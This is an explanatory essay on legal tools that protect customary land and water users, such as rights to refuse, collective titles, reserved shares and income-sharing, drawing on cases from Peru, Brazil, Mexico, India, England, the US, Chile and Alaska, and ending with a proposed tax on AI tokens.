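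In December 2024 a company led by the investor Kevin O'Leary announced plans for Wonder Valley, a data centre campus in the same territory with up to 7.5 gigawatts of its own power. The local municipality had signed a letter of intent with the company and hoped for jobs and tax revenue. In January 2025 the Nation's chief, Sheldon Sunshine, wrote to Alberta's premier that nobody had properly consulted his people, and demanded that the project stop. Canadian governments have a legal duty to consult First Nations before taking up treaty land. The developers still went on to seek permits.

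In autumn 2025, the small city of Page, Arizona, approved an agreement to sell land for a possible data centre (News From The States, *Developers eye Native nations, tribal communities for new data center projects*, 2026). The Navajo Nation gave up the land Page stands on in a 1958 exchange with the federal government, which needed a town for the workers building Glen Canyon Dam. The Nation's land still surrounds the city, but the city now has the right to sell, so Navajo families nearby could be affected by the project's demand for power and water without having any say as landowners.

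In July 2026 Indigenous leaders warned the United Nations that the rapid growth of data centres threatened their rights, and asked for help protecting their lands (Gabay, 2026, *Data centers are booming. Indigenous leaders want help protecting their lands*). Their complaints included growing pressure on water and inadequate consultation.

Gabay notes that some communities have embraced data centres for the income, and one Indigenous-led project is planned at a power plant in Alberta. A First Nation that owns part of a data centre can share in its profits and influence where it is built. At Wonder Valley, the municipality would collect the property tax, while a Cree trapper who lost trapping ground to the campus would not automatically receive a share.

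## Rights that let users refuse

The Sturgeon Lake Cree could insist that governments consult them about Wonder Valley, but they had no clear right to stop it. A farmer who owned land the project needed could normally have refused to sell. Customary users elsewhere have tried to gain more of this power to refuse through collective titles, limits on the sale of land, and rules that require their consent to a project.

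### Consent or payment

Lawyers usually describe the difference in terms that come from Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). When two people's interests conflict, the law first decides which of them has the right. It then has to decide how to protect that right:

- Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right has to buy it at a price the holder accepts.
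- Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy the right by paying a sum that a court or an official sets.
- Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell the right, even to a willing buyer.

A property rule creates a consent-based right, and a liability rule creates a payment-based one. The plot in the earlier example grows £2,000 worth of food a year and is worth £20,000 a year to an automated company. A farmer with a consent-based right can hold out for most of the £20,000 or refuse every offer. If the farmer has only a payment-based right and a court values the plot by its crop, the company pays £2,000 and keeps the other £18,000. The company gets the plot even if the farmer would have turned down £20,000.

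Users in the enclosure model were paid compensation but could not refuse, so a company with a high enough return could pay them in full and still enclose almost all the land. If they could have refused, the amount of land left open would have depended on how many of them wanted to stay.

Payment-based rights prevent one owner from holding up a project that needs land from many. If each of twenty owners could refuse to sell to a railway, any one of them could block it or demand most of its value, which is the problem English landowners took to Parliament. Most governments can therefore force owners to sell. Calabresi and Melamed point out that the owner of a house can be free to refuse a neighbour's offer (a property rule) but have to accept compensation if the government takes the house (a liability rule). So a village might be able to refuse a mining company and still lose its land to a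 ministry that takes it on the company's behalf.

They also note that shared property needs the state's help as much as private property does. If a large man grows cabbages on communal land and won't let a small man have any, the small man's right is worth nothing until somebody enforces it.

### Collective title in Peru and Brazil

A collective title gives a community, as a group, a legal right to its land. Researchers have mostly tested the effect of these titles by using satellite images to track deforestation, which should slow if a title keeps out loggers and ranchers.

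Since the mid-1970s, Peru has given more than 1,200 Indigenous communities in the Amazon title to over 11 million hectares. In 2017 four researchers published a study of 51 communities that received title between 2002 and 2007. They measured how much forest was cleared or damaged in each community every year from 2000 to 2005, and compared the changes in newly titled communities with those in communities still waiting for title. Titling teams worked along the rivers from one end of a watershed to the other, so when a community got its title probably had little to do with how threatened its forest was.

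Without title, the communities lost or damaged about 0.37 per cent of their forest a year. Receiving title reduced this by an average of 71 per cent over the year of the award and the year after. In a fully forested community of average size, about 6,300 hectares, that would mean 7 hectares lost or damaged a year instead of 23. The estimated reduction was 81 per cent in the first year and 56 per cent in the second, and the data could not show what happened later. The researchers suspected that officials and campaign groups watched newly titled communities closely at first, which would explain why the effect was immediate and then seemed to fade.

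*Potential of different area-based governance mechanisms for achieving Global Biodiversity Framework goals* (2026) covers a longer period and gives a smaller figure. It estimates that Indigenous lands in the Peruvian Amazon lost 21 per cent less forest between 2005 and 2021 than they would have lost without protection. This is the effect of Indigenous lands in general, not of a new land title, but it is probably a better guide to what communities can expect over decades.

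Brazil recognises Indigenous territories in stages, ending with a presidential decree known as homologation. By 2016, 487 territories had reached this stage and 239 had not. Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi (2020) compared land just inside the territories' borders with land just outside, before and after the decree. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of their work, *Stronger Property Rights Slow Deforestation in the Amazon*, deforestation inside the borders fell by 2 percentage points in the five years after homologation, from a baseline of 3 per cent. It fell by only 0.2 points in territories that the government had declared but not yet homologated, and did not change in those that never got the decree. Living on the land and having an official boundary were apparently not enough without the constitutional protection and federal enforcement that the decree adds.

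Baragwanath, Bayi and Shinde found in *Collective property rights lead to secondary forest growth in the Brazilian Amazon* (2023) that forest also grew back faster on cleared land after the decree. They found no link between earlier deforestation and the timing of the decree, which makes the comparison more convincing. But a community needs the president's signature to get this protection, and the number of decrees has varied from none to 70 a year. Jair Bolsonaro signed none during his presidency.

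Homologation also requires settlers who are not Indigenous to leave the territory, and the government resettles and compensates them. Their right is payment-based, and their removal helps secure the Indigenous community's right.

### Titles that made no difference to the forest

BenYishay, Heuser and colleagues (2016), in *Indigenous Land Rights and Deforestation*, found no effect of formal land rights on deforestation in Brazil. The programme they studied formalised the rights of 106 Indigenous communities, which together held more than 38 million hectares, from 1995 to 2008. Satellite measurements of greenness changed no differently in these communities than in similar ones without formal rights, even where the programme paid for patrols and control posts. Few of the communities had been losing much forest, so there was little loss to prevent.

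This does not fully explain why the two Brazilian results differ, because BenYishay and colleagues also found no effect in forests near the borders, where the threat should be greatest. A likelier explanation is that they dated formalisation from when officials mark out the boundary, which happens before the decree. Baragwanath and Bayi also found very little effect at that stage.

In Indonesia, some community land titles may have increased deforestation. Kraus, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *No aggregate deforestation reductions from rollout of community land titles in Indonesia yet*, compared 4,349 areas that received community titles with areas the government had chosen for titles later. Forest loss rose by roughly 15 per cent after villages received titles meant mainly for conservation, though the true increase could be as low as 2 per cent. On small community timber plantations, the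 loss of already degraded natural forest fell by more than half. The titles last 35 years and allow only certain uses, such as gathering forest products. Kraus and colleagues suggest that many villages could not afford to patrol their forests, and that some may have cleared land for profitable crops such as oil palm once they no longer feared losing the land.

Individual titles can have a similar effect. In a study of 10,647 landholders in the Brazilian Amazon, those with small and medium holdings cleared more forest in response to a titling programme, and titled landholders responded more strongly to crop and cattle prices.

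These results are bad for conservation, but forest cover is only an indirect measure of whether people can keep others off their land. A village that clears its own forest to plant oil palm, for example, still has its land. The satellite studies also mostly test titles against loggers, ranchers and squatters, who usually have no legal claim, so they don't show whether a title would stop a company with a government licence.

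A formal title is also only part of what makes land rights secure. Virginia Tech's *Researchers find secure land rights protect the rainforest* (2025) reports that in the Brazilian Amazon, socially recognised land rights did more than formal titles to encourage people to look after the forest.

### Mexico's ejidos

A collective title does not necessarily stop the group, or its members, from selling the land. Mexico once had one of the world's strictest bans on sale. Between 1914 and 1992, its government broke up large estates and gave the land to peasant communities called ejidos. Each member had a plot to farm and could use shared forest and pasture. Members could not legally sell their plots, rent them out or hire workers, although some did. Anyone who left a plot uncultivated for two years in a row could lose it.

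These rules made it hard for outsiders to buy the land, but they also tied families to it. A son who could earn more in the city might have to stay and grow maize for the family to keep its plot.

Mexico's government changed the constitution in 1992 as it prepared for free trade with the United States and Canada. Over the next fourteen years, it gave more than 3.6 million families certificates for their plots. They could rent out their land, sell it to other members of their farming community or leave it unplanted. To sell to an outsider, members first needed their community assembly's permission to turn plots into full private property, which takes two-thirds of the votes at a meeting attended by at least three-quarters of the members.

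De Janvry, Emerick and colleagues (2015), in *Delinking Land Rights from Land Use*, compared ejidos that received certificates at different times. Certification raised the share of households with a migrant member by 1.5 percentage points, or 28 per cent of the average rate. Communities lost a further 4 per cent of their population, about 70,000 people during the 1990s. The area under crops hardly changed because the remaining farmers took over the land, and farms grew by 5 to 10 per cent on average. Households also spent more on non-food items. Most of this happened without land sales to outsiders, which a certificate alone did not allow.

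According to Torres-Mazuera's *Privatización, acaparamiento y mercantilización de la propiedad social* (2023), only 3.4 per cent of the land that ejidos and similar communities held in 1991 had become private property by 2021. Many people had expected the ejidos to disappear. Ejidos and similar communities still hold 50.8 per cent of Mexico, as Domínguez Gutiérrez, Nicolás Jiménez and colleagues report in *Atlas de la Propiedad Social de la Tierra en México 2024*.

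The 3.4 per cent figure understates the risk to the land. Most conversions were for towns and tourist resorts, where investors want full title. Torres-Mazuera explains that mines, wind farms and solar farms don't need it, because they can use ejido land under thirty-year contracts. Some businesspeople and lawyers have also paid assemblies to admit them as members, then used their membership to get control of large areas. The law forbids any member to hold more than 5 per cent of an ejido's land, according to Land Portal, but several investors can join the same ejido.

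### How American tribes lost two-thirds of their land

The United States made tribal land saleable with far fewer safeguards. The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, let the president divide a reservation into private plots whether or not the tribe agreed. The head of a family typically got 160 acres (65 hectares). The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, and the owner could not sell it during that time. After that, the owner could sell or mortgage it, and the county could tax it.

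In 1906 Congress let officials end the trust period early for owners they considered competent, and officials sometimes did this against the owner's wishes. Many families had little cash and sold their plots to pay debts, or lost them when they could not pay the property tax.

Tribal land shrank from 138 million acres (56 million hectares) in 1887 to 48 million acres (19 million hectares) in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. Much of what remained was desert or close to it. Sales by individual owners account for only about 27 million of the 90 million acres lost. Around 60 million were land that tribes ceded or that the government opened to settlers as "surplus" once it had handed out the plots. A ban on private sales would therefore not have prevented most of the loss, although people often tell this history as a warning against letting poor people sell land.

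Some tribes had a right to refuse. An 1867 treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche required three-quarters of the adult men to agree before the tribes gave up any more of their reservation. Congress opened the reservation to settlers in 1900 although too few men had signed. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued, and in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override the treaty. The court called the exchange of land for money "a mere change in the form of investment". In effect, the ruling replaced the tribes' right to refuse with a right to be paid a price set by Congress.

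Mexico's reform left much more of the decision to landholders than allotment did. The ejido's assembly had to vote before anyone could sell land to outsiders, and the government did not declare half of the ejido's land surplus.

### Poverty and credit

Critics of unsaleable land usually argue that it keeps its holders poor, because they can't sell it or borrow against it. In Brazil, Indigenous territories are collective property that nobody may sell or mortgage. *Socio-economic and environmental trade-offs in Amazonian protected areas and Indigenous territories* (Den Braber, Oldekop and colleagues, 2024) compared places that became Indigenous territories after 2000 with similar unprotected places. By 2010 the territories had lost 69 per cent less forest, but household incomes there had risen 24.8 per cent less.

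Many of these communities live largely outside the market, and money income does not fully account for the fish, game and home-grown food they eat. The census areas also include some people who live near a territory rather than in it. So the income gap may overstate how much worse off the communities were. The gap still matters if a family needs cash for medicine or school. Den Braber and colleagues conclude that securing land rights is not enough by itself to prevent further disadvantage.

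There is less evidence that saleable land would help them borrow. De Janvry and colleagues note that earlier studies found no increase in bank lending against land after people received titles. Mexico's certificates do not settle the question, because the government designed them to limit mortgages. A plot is useful as security only if the lender can take it when the borrower defaults, so a farmer who borrows for seed and loses the harvest to drought could also lose the farm, as happened to many allotment owners.

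Limits on sale can also make land harder to use. When the owner of an allotment in trust died, the heirs usually inherited shares in it, which were divided again among their own heirs. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract with 439 owners. The tract earned $1,080 a year, and a third of the owners received less than five cents each. The government spent an estimated $17,560 a year administering it. A village that holds its land collectively avoids this problem, because a member's death does not divide the title.

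A ban on sale also overrides what some holders want. Calabresi and Melamed ask why a society would give people a particular good instead of money, unless it thought it knew better than they did what they needed. One reason is that a sale can hurt people who have no part in it. If a landowner sells to a polluter, the neighbours suffer. Similarly, when a family sells its land and leaves a district of outsiders, the neighbours lose a trading partner, and they may be too many or too poor to pay the family to stay.

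The cost of refusing to sell would grow with the automated sector. On the example plot it is already £18,000 a year, nine times the value of the crop. Short leases are a possible compromise. A village could lease a tenth of its land, spend the rent on a clinic and keep the rest for grazing. The lease would need a fixed end date and a rent that rises with the value of the land. Otherwise, the village could end up with a fixed payment like the one that left outsiders poorer in the enclosure model.

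### When consent is a veto

International law gives Indigenous peoples a right to take part in decisions about their land, but often not the final say. The International Labour Organization's Convention 169, adopted in 1989, binds the two dozen or so countries that have ratified it, mostly in Latin America. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, is not a treaty, but courts and governments have used it to interpret their own laws. Both recognise rights to land that Indigenous peoples have traditionally occupied, whether or not they hold a state title.

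The Declaration's standard is free, prior and informed consent. People must be able to decide without pressure, before the project begins, and with enough information to understand what it would do. The effect of a refusal depends on what they were asked to consent to.

| Decision | Convention 169 | UN Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| A project on their land | Governments must consult in good faith and aim for agreement | Governments must consult in good faith in order to obtain consent |
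| Mining of minerals the state owns | Governments must consult first, compensate for damage and share benefits where possible | Same as for other projects |
| Moving people off their land | Governments need consent, but can go ahead without it after a legal procedure | No relocation without consent |
| Storing hazardous materials on their land | No specific rule | No storage without consent |

For most mines and power projects, a government can argue that it has done its duty if it honestly sought consent and failed to get it. Indigenous organisations generally read the Declaration as giving them a veto, and many governments disagree. Regional courts have sometimes required more than the texts do. In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Suriname needed the Saramaka people's consent, not just consultation, for large projects with a major impact on their territory.

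National law can give a clearer veto. In Australia's Northern Territory, a 1976 law lets the traditional owners of Aboriginal land refuse mineral exploration. If they allow exploration, they cannot later refuse the mine, so they have to decide before anyone knows what is in the ground. The federal government can also override a refusal in the national interest.

### Niyamgiri

India has not ratified Convention 169, but one of the best-known refusals of a mine happened there under Indian law. About 8,000 Dongria Kondh live in the Niyamgiri hills in the eastern state of Odisha. They grow crops on the slopes, gather food in the forest and worship Niyam Raja, the god of the hills. The top of the range holds roughly 70 million tonnes of bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium.

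Vedanta, a mining group then listed in London, built a refinery at Lanjigarh, at the foot of the hills, before it had permission to mine them. The state-owned Orissa Mining Corporation was to supply the bauxite in partnership with a Vedanta company. In 2008 the Supreme Court allowed the plan to proceed on conditions, including that the company spend 5 per cent of the project's profits or 100 million rupees a year, whichever was more, on local development. At that point the Dongria Kondh had at most a payment-based right, and nobody had asked them to agree to the amount.

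The Forest Rights Act, which Parliament had passed in 2006, improved their position. It recognises forest peoples' rights to land they have long used, and gives village assemblies the power to protect it. A 2009 government order also required officials to get the assemblies' consent before releasing forest for other uses. In 2010 a committee under N. C. Saxena, a retired civil servant, reported that the project had violated these rights. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, then refused the project final clearance to use the forest.

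The mining corporation challenged the refusal in the Supreme Court. In April 2013 the judges sent the matter to the village assemblies. The villagers had three months to consider their claims to the land, including whether the mine would interfere with their right to worship Niyam Raja. A judge would observe the meetings, and the environment ministry would make the final decision in light of the results.

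More than a hundred villages lie in and around the hills, but the state government chose only twelve to vote. Campaigners objected that this left out most of the people affected. The twelve assemblies met in July and August 2013, and all of them rejected the mine. The ministry refused permission in January 2014. In 2016 the Supreme Court rejected the corporation's attempt to make the assemblies vote again.

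The villages did not have a formal veto. The ministry could have approved the mine after the votes, although it would have had great difficulty defending that decision in court. But the process did not allow the company to settle the matter with a higher offer. Several speakers at the assemblies talked about their god and their streams, for which no official had a price.

The refinery kept running on bauxite from elsewhere. In 2023 Vedanta won an auction for another deposit in the same region, at Sijimali. Villagers there have accused officials of forging assembly resolutions in favour of the mine.

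### Who can refuse what

A right to refuse protects the people who hold it from being outbid, as long as they keep refusing. It doesn't protect tenants, because the landlord holds the right and may want to accept. In an ejido, only members vote. Just 27 per cent of members are women, and many young residents are not members.

Group consent can also leave a minority unable to refuse. Suppose ninety members own 900 hectares in equal shares, and a company offers to lease the land for £20,000 a hectare a year, or £200,000 for each member. If two-thirds of the members can approve the lease, sixty people can commit the other thirty, even if those thirty would rather keep their pasture. In effect, the thirty have only a right to be paid. Requiring everyone to agree would protect them, but then one member could stop the other eighty-nine from leasing any land.

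A right to refuse protects users against reassignment only as far as the state respects it. Even a good collective title often leaves the state owning the resource a company wants. Peruvian communities own their farmland outright but have only a right to use their forest, which remains state property. In Brazil the state owns the subsoil under Indigenous territories, and outsiders can extract minerals after consulting the community and Congress. A ban on sale does not stop a government from taking land by statute, as the US Congress did from the Kiowa and Comanche. The Dongria Kondh in India did better because a statute recognised their claim and the Supreme Court made the government follow it, but Parliament could still change the statute.

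Depletion is even harder to refuse, because the damage often starts on land where the people affected have no right of refusal. The assemblies at Niyamgiri could reject a mine on the hilltop, but that gave people near the Lanjigarh refinery no control over its dust and waste.

The law can also let people refuse harmful activity on land they don't own. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, residents who can get a court order to stop a factory's smoke can make the factory buy their agreement, but if they can only claim damages, the factory can keep polluting and pay for the harm. The law could likewise let a smallholder stop a neighbour's pumps from draining her well. But thousands of people may pump from the same aquifer, and if each of them could veto everyone else's pumping, no one could draw any water.

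## Keeping part of the resource, or of its income, out of the market

A government can protect people who share an aquifer without letting each of them veto everyone else's pumping. It can set aside some of the water for them and let others compete for the rest. The law keeps this reserved share for certain users or purposes, whatever anyone else would pay. Or the government can let the highest bidders have all the water and give people part of the income.

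### The Charter of the Forest

In thirteenth-century England, a "forest" was any land where special laws protected the king's deer and boar. It could include farmland, villages and parts of towns. People who lived there could not hunt, cut down trees for fuel, fence their crops against the deer or graze animals on uncultivated land. At its largest, in the twelfth century, the royal forest covered perhaps a third of England, according to *The Royal Forest During the Reign of Henry III, 1227-72* (Ford, 2025).

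In 1217 the regents for the young Henry III issued the Charter of the Forest as a companion to Magna Carta. The text, translated in *The Charter of the Forest of King Henry III* (St John's College, Oxford), removed land from the forest if earlier kings had wrongly included it. Where the king's own woods stayed forest, people kept their customary pasture and other uses. Merchants who carted wood away still paid a toll, but people who carried wood, bark or charcoal on their backs to sell did not. Poachers no longer faced death or mutilation, but could still be imprisoned for a year and a day.

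The charter protected customary uses but did not guarantee anyone a particular quantity. A free man could build a mill or a pond on his forest land only if it did no harm to a neighbour. *Carta de Foresta* (Magraw and Thomure, 2017) says that a farmer whose fields were flooded could take the builder to court. It also says that the charter applied to everyone in England, which overstates its reach. *The Forest Charter and the Scribe* (Million, 2018) quotes the historian David Carpenter's objection that the charter's main concessions went to "free men", which excluded the large unfree part of the population. The toll exemption was not limited to free men.

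In 1227, when Henry began to rule for himself, he tried to reverse some of the agreements that had taken land out of the forest. Kings confirmed the charter at least 30 times in its first two centuries, as Magraw and Thomure note, partly because they kept trying to escape it. Despite the charter, later enclosures reduced both the forests and people's access to them. Parliament repealed most of what was left of the charter in 1971.

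### Epping Forest

Loughton, a village north-east of London, lay within one of these old royal forests. Its inhabitants had the right to lop branches for firewood from 12 November to 23 April. In the 1850s the Crown sold its own rights over the Loughton part of Epping Forest to the lord of the manor. In 1864 his son, J. W. Maitland, the village rector, began to enclose about 1,000 acres of it. The larger tenants agreed to let Maitland keep two-thirds of the land and took the rest.

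Victoria County History's *Loughton and the preservation of Epping Forest* (1956) reports that in 1866 magistrates fined Samuel Willingale and two of his cousins for damaging trees, and all three chose a week in prison over paying. Samuel's father Thomas, a woodman, sued Maitland to defend the lopping right. The newly formed Commons Preservation Society paid for the case, but it lapsed when Thomas died in 1870.

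People in east London also used the forest, mostly for recreation. In July 1871, thousands of them gathered on Wanstead Flats, at the forest's southern edge, to protest against new fences, according to the Open Spaces Society's *Saving ‘the People’s Forest’* (2021). That summer the City of London went to court. It could sue as a commoner because it owned a nearby cemetery on land that came with grazing rights in the forest.

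The City won in 1874. The judge, Sir George Jessel, barred the lords from enclosing any more of the forest and ordered them to take down fences less than twenty years old. The Spectator reported that enclosing the land would have needed the consent of every landholder in twenty parishes, and that the defendants' tactics "would have ruined any private suitor". The City spent about £33,000 on the litigation and related inquiries, far more than a woodman could have raised.

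Until 1878, the forest's protection was a right to refuse. The Epping Forest Act of that year replaced this right with a reserved share, by requiring the City to keep the forest open for public recreation. Landowners had enclosed about 3,000 of its 6,000 acres, and had to give back nearly everything they had not built on. In 1870, the government had proposed a compromise that would have kept only 600 acres for the public.

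But the Act also ended lopping. The City paid £7,000 for the right, of which about £1,000 went to cottagers who had used it. The rest paid for a village hall. Parliament had reserved the land for recreation, which most benefited people who didn't need to live off it. Londoners could walk there, but the people who had gone to prison for their firewood had to find another source of fuel.

Later laws extended some of this protection to other commons. In 1925 Parliament required a minister's consent for fences or buildings that would block access to a common. The Commons Act 2006 applied a similar rule to all registered common land, and anyone may ask a county court to order the removal of unlawful works. The Act also stops most commoners from selling a grazing right separately from the land it belongs to, which makes it harder for a developer to buy up the rights.

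These laws have kept a good deal of land open. England and Wales still have about 572,000 hectares of common land, and the public may walk on nearly all of it, according to *Commons Act 2006* (2006), notes on the Act by Defra, the environment department. But many of the rights to graze animals or gather fuel fell out of use in the twentieth century, and others lapsed because their holders missed a deadline to register them under a 1965 law.

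### Water for American reservations

In the western United States, rights to river water generally depend on when each user first put the water to productive use (Sanchez and Edwards, 2025). In a shortage, the user with the earliest date takes their full amount before the next user gets any. This disadvantages a community that has lived beside a river for centuries but has only recently been able to build a canal.

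In 1888 the United States created the Fort Belknap reservation in Montana for the Gros Ventre and Assiniboine peoples, with the Milk River as its northern boundary. Settlers upstream then built dams and diverted the river. The federal government sued them on the tribes' behalf, and in *Henry Winters v. United States* (1908) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order protecting about 125 cubic feet of water a second (5,000 "inches") for the reservation. The court held that when the government set aside dry land for the tribes to farm, it also set aside the water they would need. Their right therefore dated from 1888, even for water they had not yet used.

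Suppose a river carries 100 units of water. Settlers began taking 80 units in 1895. A tribe whose reservation dates from 1888 needs 60 units but does not finish its canal until 1905. Under the ordinary rule, the tribe gets the 20 units left over. Under the Winters doctrine, it gets 60 and the settlers get 40. If a drought cuts the river to 70 units, the tribe still gets 60 and the settlers get 10.

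Courts have since measured many of these rights by how much reservation land could practicably be irrigated. The right can also cover groundwater, according to *Tribal Water Rights in California* (Grenier and Gray, 2026). This matters if a neighbour drills a deeper well. Tribes can sue for themselves, or the federal government can sue for them, but tribes can't always make it sue. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that an 1868 treaty did not oblige the government to take active steps to secure water for the Navajo Nation.

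By 2022, 46 tribes had established rights to 10.7 million acre-feet of water, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Beyond paper water*. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep. Settling a claim took 22 years on average, and 145 eligible reservations remained. More recent settlements have given tribes less water and more money.

Winning a water right has not always brought much water to a tribe's fields. Sanchez, Leonard and Edwards (2023), in *Paper Water, Wet Water, and the Recognition of Indigenous Property Rights*, used satellite data to compare reservations before and after they settled their claims. Settlements increased the area under crops and hay by 8.7 per cent, but many tribes were using only a fraction of their water, even counting what they leased to others. The researchers attribute part of this underuse to restrictions on land ownership, some dating from the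 allotment policy.

State courts have also limited what tribes may do with the water. In 1992 Wyoming's Supreme Court ruled that the tribes of the Wind River reservation could not decide for themselves to leave irrigation water in the river for fish.

### Mono Lake and the public trust

A government may have promised all of a river's water before anyone thinks of reserving some. In 1940 California gave Los Angeles permits to divert four of the streams that feed Mono Lake, a salty lake east of the Sierra Nevada. By 1982 the lake had fallen about 45 feet and become roughly twice as salty.

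Local campaigners and the National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, sued under the public trust doctrine, which says that the state holds navigable waters in trust for the public and cannot simply give them away. In 1983 California's Supreme Court agreed that the doctrine applied to the streams that fed the lake. Los Angeles had valid permits, but nobody could acquire a permanent right to take water in a way that harmed the trust. The state therefore had to consider the damage and could reduce rights it had already granted.

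Any member of the public may bring such a case in California, even if they own no land or water. But the court did not reserve a specific amount of water. It accepted that the state might sometimes have to allow harmful diversions, and left regulators to decide when.

In 1994 the state water board set a target level for the lake of 6,392 feet above sea level, about 20 feet above the lowest level it had reached. Until the lake got close to that target, Los Angeles could take at most 16,000 acre-feet a year, roughly a fifth of what it had been taking. The board expected the lake to recover in about twenty years, but after thirty it was still about 8 feet short.

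The judges were concerned with the lake's scenery, air and birds. The Kutzadika'a people had long gathered the pupae of the lake's flies for food, but the case did not depend on their use of the lake. A higher lake still protects the flies. The doctrine could similarly help outsiders who live on a river that other people care about, but it would do little for a village on a little-known stream.

### Drinking water in Chile

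Chile's reform of April 2022 declared access to water and sanitation a human right. Officials must now give priority to drinking, sanitation and household subsistence when they grant water rights or restrict their use. Subsistence includes water for a family's animals and for the fruit and vegetables it needs to live on. The state may also reserve unallocated water for people and ecosystems. New rights generally last up to thirty years. Most rights granted under the 1981 code remain permanent, but holders can lose them by leaving them unused.

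The law does not guarantee each person a set number of litres, and the national water authority handles most enforcement. In much of northern and central Chile, the state had allocated most of the water before the reform, so it had little left to reserve. In a September 2022 referendum, voters rejected a draft constitution that would have gone much further by making water something nobody could own.

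Even a well-enforced priority for household use would leave many farmers at risk of losing their living, because it would not cover the water their crops need. Suppose a family of four uses 100 litres per person per day at home, or 146 cubic metres a year. If its five hectares of crops need 8,000 cubic metres per hectare each year, the farm uses 40,000 cubic metres, over 270 times as much as the household.

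That difference also makes drinking water fairly easy to reserve. The 7.6 million litres a day in Google's original plan for Uruguay would supply 76,000 people at 100 litres each. Reserving enough to grow their food would take far more water and meet far more opposition.

### Why the landless might be owed something

The usual philosophical case for sharing income from land begins with John Locke's account of property. In 1689 Locke argued that people can make part of a commons their own by working on it, provided there is "enough, and as good left in common for others". Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso. If one villager fences a hectare and a thousand similar hectares remain, nobody has much to complain about. The difficulty comes when someone fences the last hectare and leaves nothing for anyone else.

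Read literally, Locke's proviso supports a reserved share, because it requires anyone who takes land to leave others land that is as good. Locke thought enclosed land was so much more productive that even people without land could end up better off. Robert Nozick later defended a weaker reading, under which an owner only has to make sure that others are no worse off than if the land had stayed open. Money could then replace land, although the parties might disagree about how much was enough.

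In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), the American journalist Henry George proposed that the government tax away the rent of the land itself, which he thought came from the growth of the whole community. Owners would keep their land and everything they earned from buildings, drainage and work. George wanted to spend the money on public purposes, but a government could also divide it equally among residents.

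Suppose a country has a million people and a million identical plots, each worth £20,000 a year in rent. Taxing all of that rent would raise £20 billion, enough to pay each person £20,000. Someone who farms a single plot would pay £20,000 and get it all back. The owner of ten plots would pay £200,000 and get back £20,000. A nurse with no land would receive enough to rent a plot. If rents rose tenfold, so would the payments, and everybody could still afford the same amount of land.

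In this example, money protects access to land as well as a reserved share would, but only if the government taxes all of the rent and returns all of it. If it returned only a quarter, each person could afford a quarter of a plot. It would also have to pay promptly, since a farmer with £2,000 worth of crops can't wait long for a £20,000 refund.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Its constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties, mostly from oil, into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund invests the money around the world, and the dividend comes from its earnings. Nearly everyone, including children, can claim the same amount if they have lived in the state for a full year and intend to stay.

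The dividend payments reduce poverty. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey, of the University of Alaska Anchorage, estimated in 2016 that without them, another 15,000 to 25,000 of the state's roughly 740,000 people would fall below the poverty line each year. Berman later found that the payments also reduced poverty substantially among rural Indigenous families, though by less over time. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments had no effect on overall employment, though more people worked part-time.

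Alaska's constitution protects the fund's savings but not the dividend paid to residents. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by half, to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the legislature and the governor decide each year how much to pay. Since 2018 the state has also used the fund's earnings for schools and other services, so a larger dividend leaves less money for the budget.

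The first dividend and the 2025 dividend were both $1,000, though prices had more than tripled in between. The dividend was much higher in some years, but a family could not have relied on it to keep up with rent.

### Agreements with a single project

A community can also negotiate a share of the income from one project. In a community benefit agreement, a developer promises local groups jobs, housing, payments or other benefits, and the groups usually promise to support the project or at least not to oppose it. Mining companies in Canada sign similar contracts with Indigenous communities. Under the Raglan Agreement of 1995, Inuit communities in northern Quebec receive a share of the profits from a nickel mine.

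People who could have refused a project tend to get the best terms. The Red Dog zinc mine in north-west Alaska stands on land owned by NANA, a corporation whose shareholders are Iñupiat. NANA's agreement with the mining company gave it 25 per cent of the mine's net proceeds from 2007, rising by 5 percentage points every five years to a maximum of 50 per cent. Federal law requires NANA to pass on much of this money to other Native corporations, and the payments will end when the ore runs out.

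A group with no land to withhold has to rely on its ability to delay a project, and usually only those who sign the resulting contract can enforce it. In 2005 eight groups signed an agreement with the developer of Atlantic Yards, a large project in Brooklyn. Several of them received money from the developer, which never hired the independent monitor the agreement required. Residents who had not signed had little power to enforce the agreement.

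### A tax on tokens

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing the use of AI. Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and companies typically charge customers by the token. The government would add a percentage to that charge. The money would go to the country where the customer lives, so countries without AI companies or data centres could also collect it.

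Companies might report fewer tokens than they sell. Irwin and colleagues suggest that the cloud companies that run the models could check the figures against their own records. If that failed, the government could charge a standard rate for each kind of model or, as a last resort, inspect the model's internal workings. They acknowledge that only the inspection would work today. A company that ran a model on its own computers could also avoid the tax unless the government kept track of the chips.

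The larger difficulty for outsiders is that the tax would apply only to final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. One business could therefore use another's AI without paying the tax. If an automated mine sold ore to an automated steelworks, the AI systems that ran both would be exempt. Irwin and colleagues say that their proposal is for an economy in which humans are still the main consumers. A country of herders who rarely used AI would also collect very little, even if companies abroad used AI to plan mines on its land.

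Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax would be steadier than a tax on computation. If a more efficient model needed half as much computation to write the same text, the number of tokens would stay the same. But they define the tax as a percentage of the price, so if the price of those tokens fell by half, the revenue would too, unless people used more of them. A payment to outsiders that depended on the price of AI could therefore shrink as AI became cheaper, while cheaper AI was pushing up the price of land.

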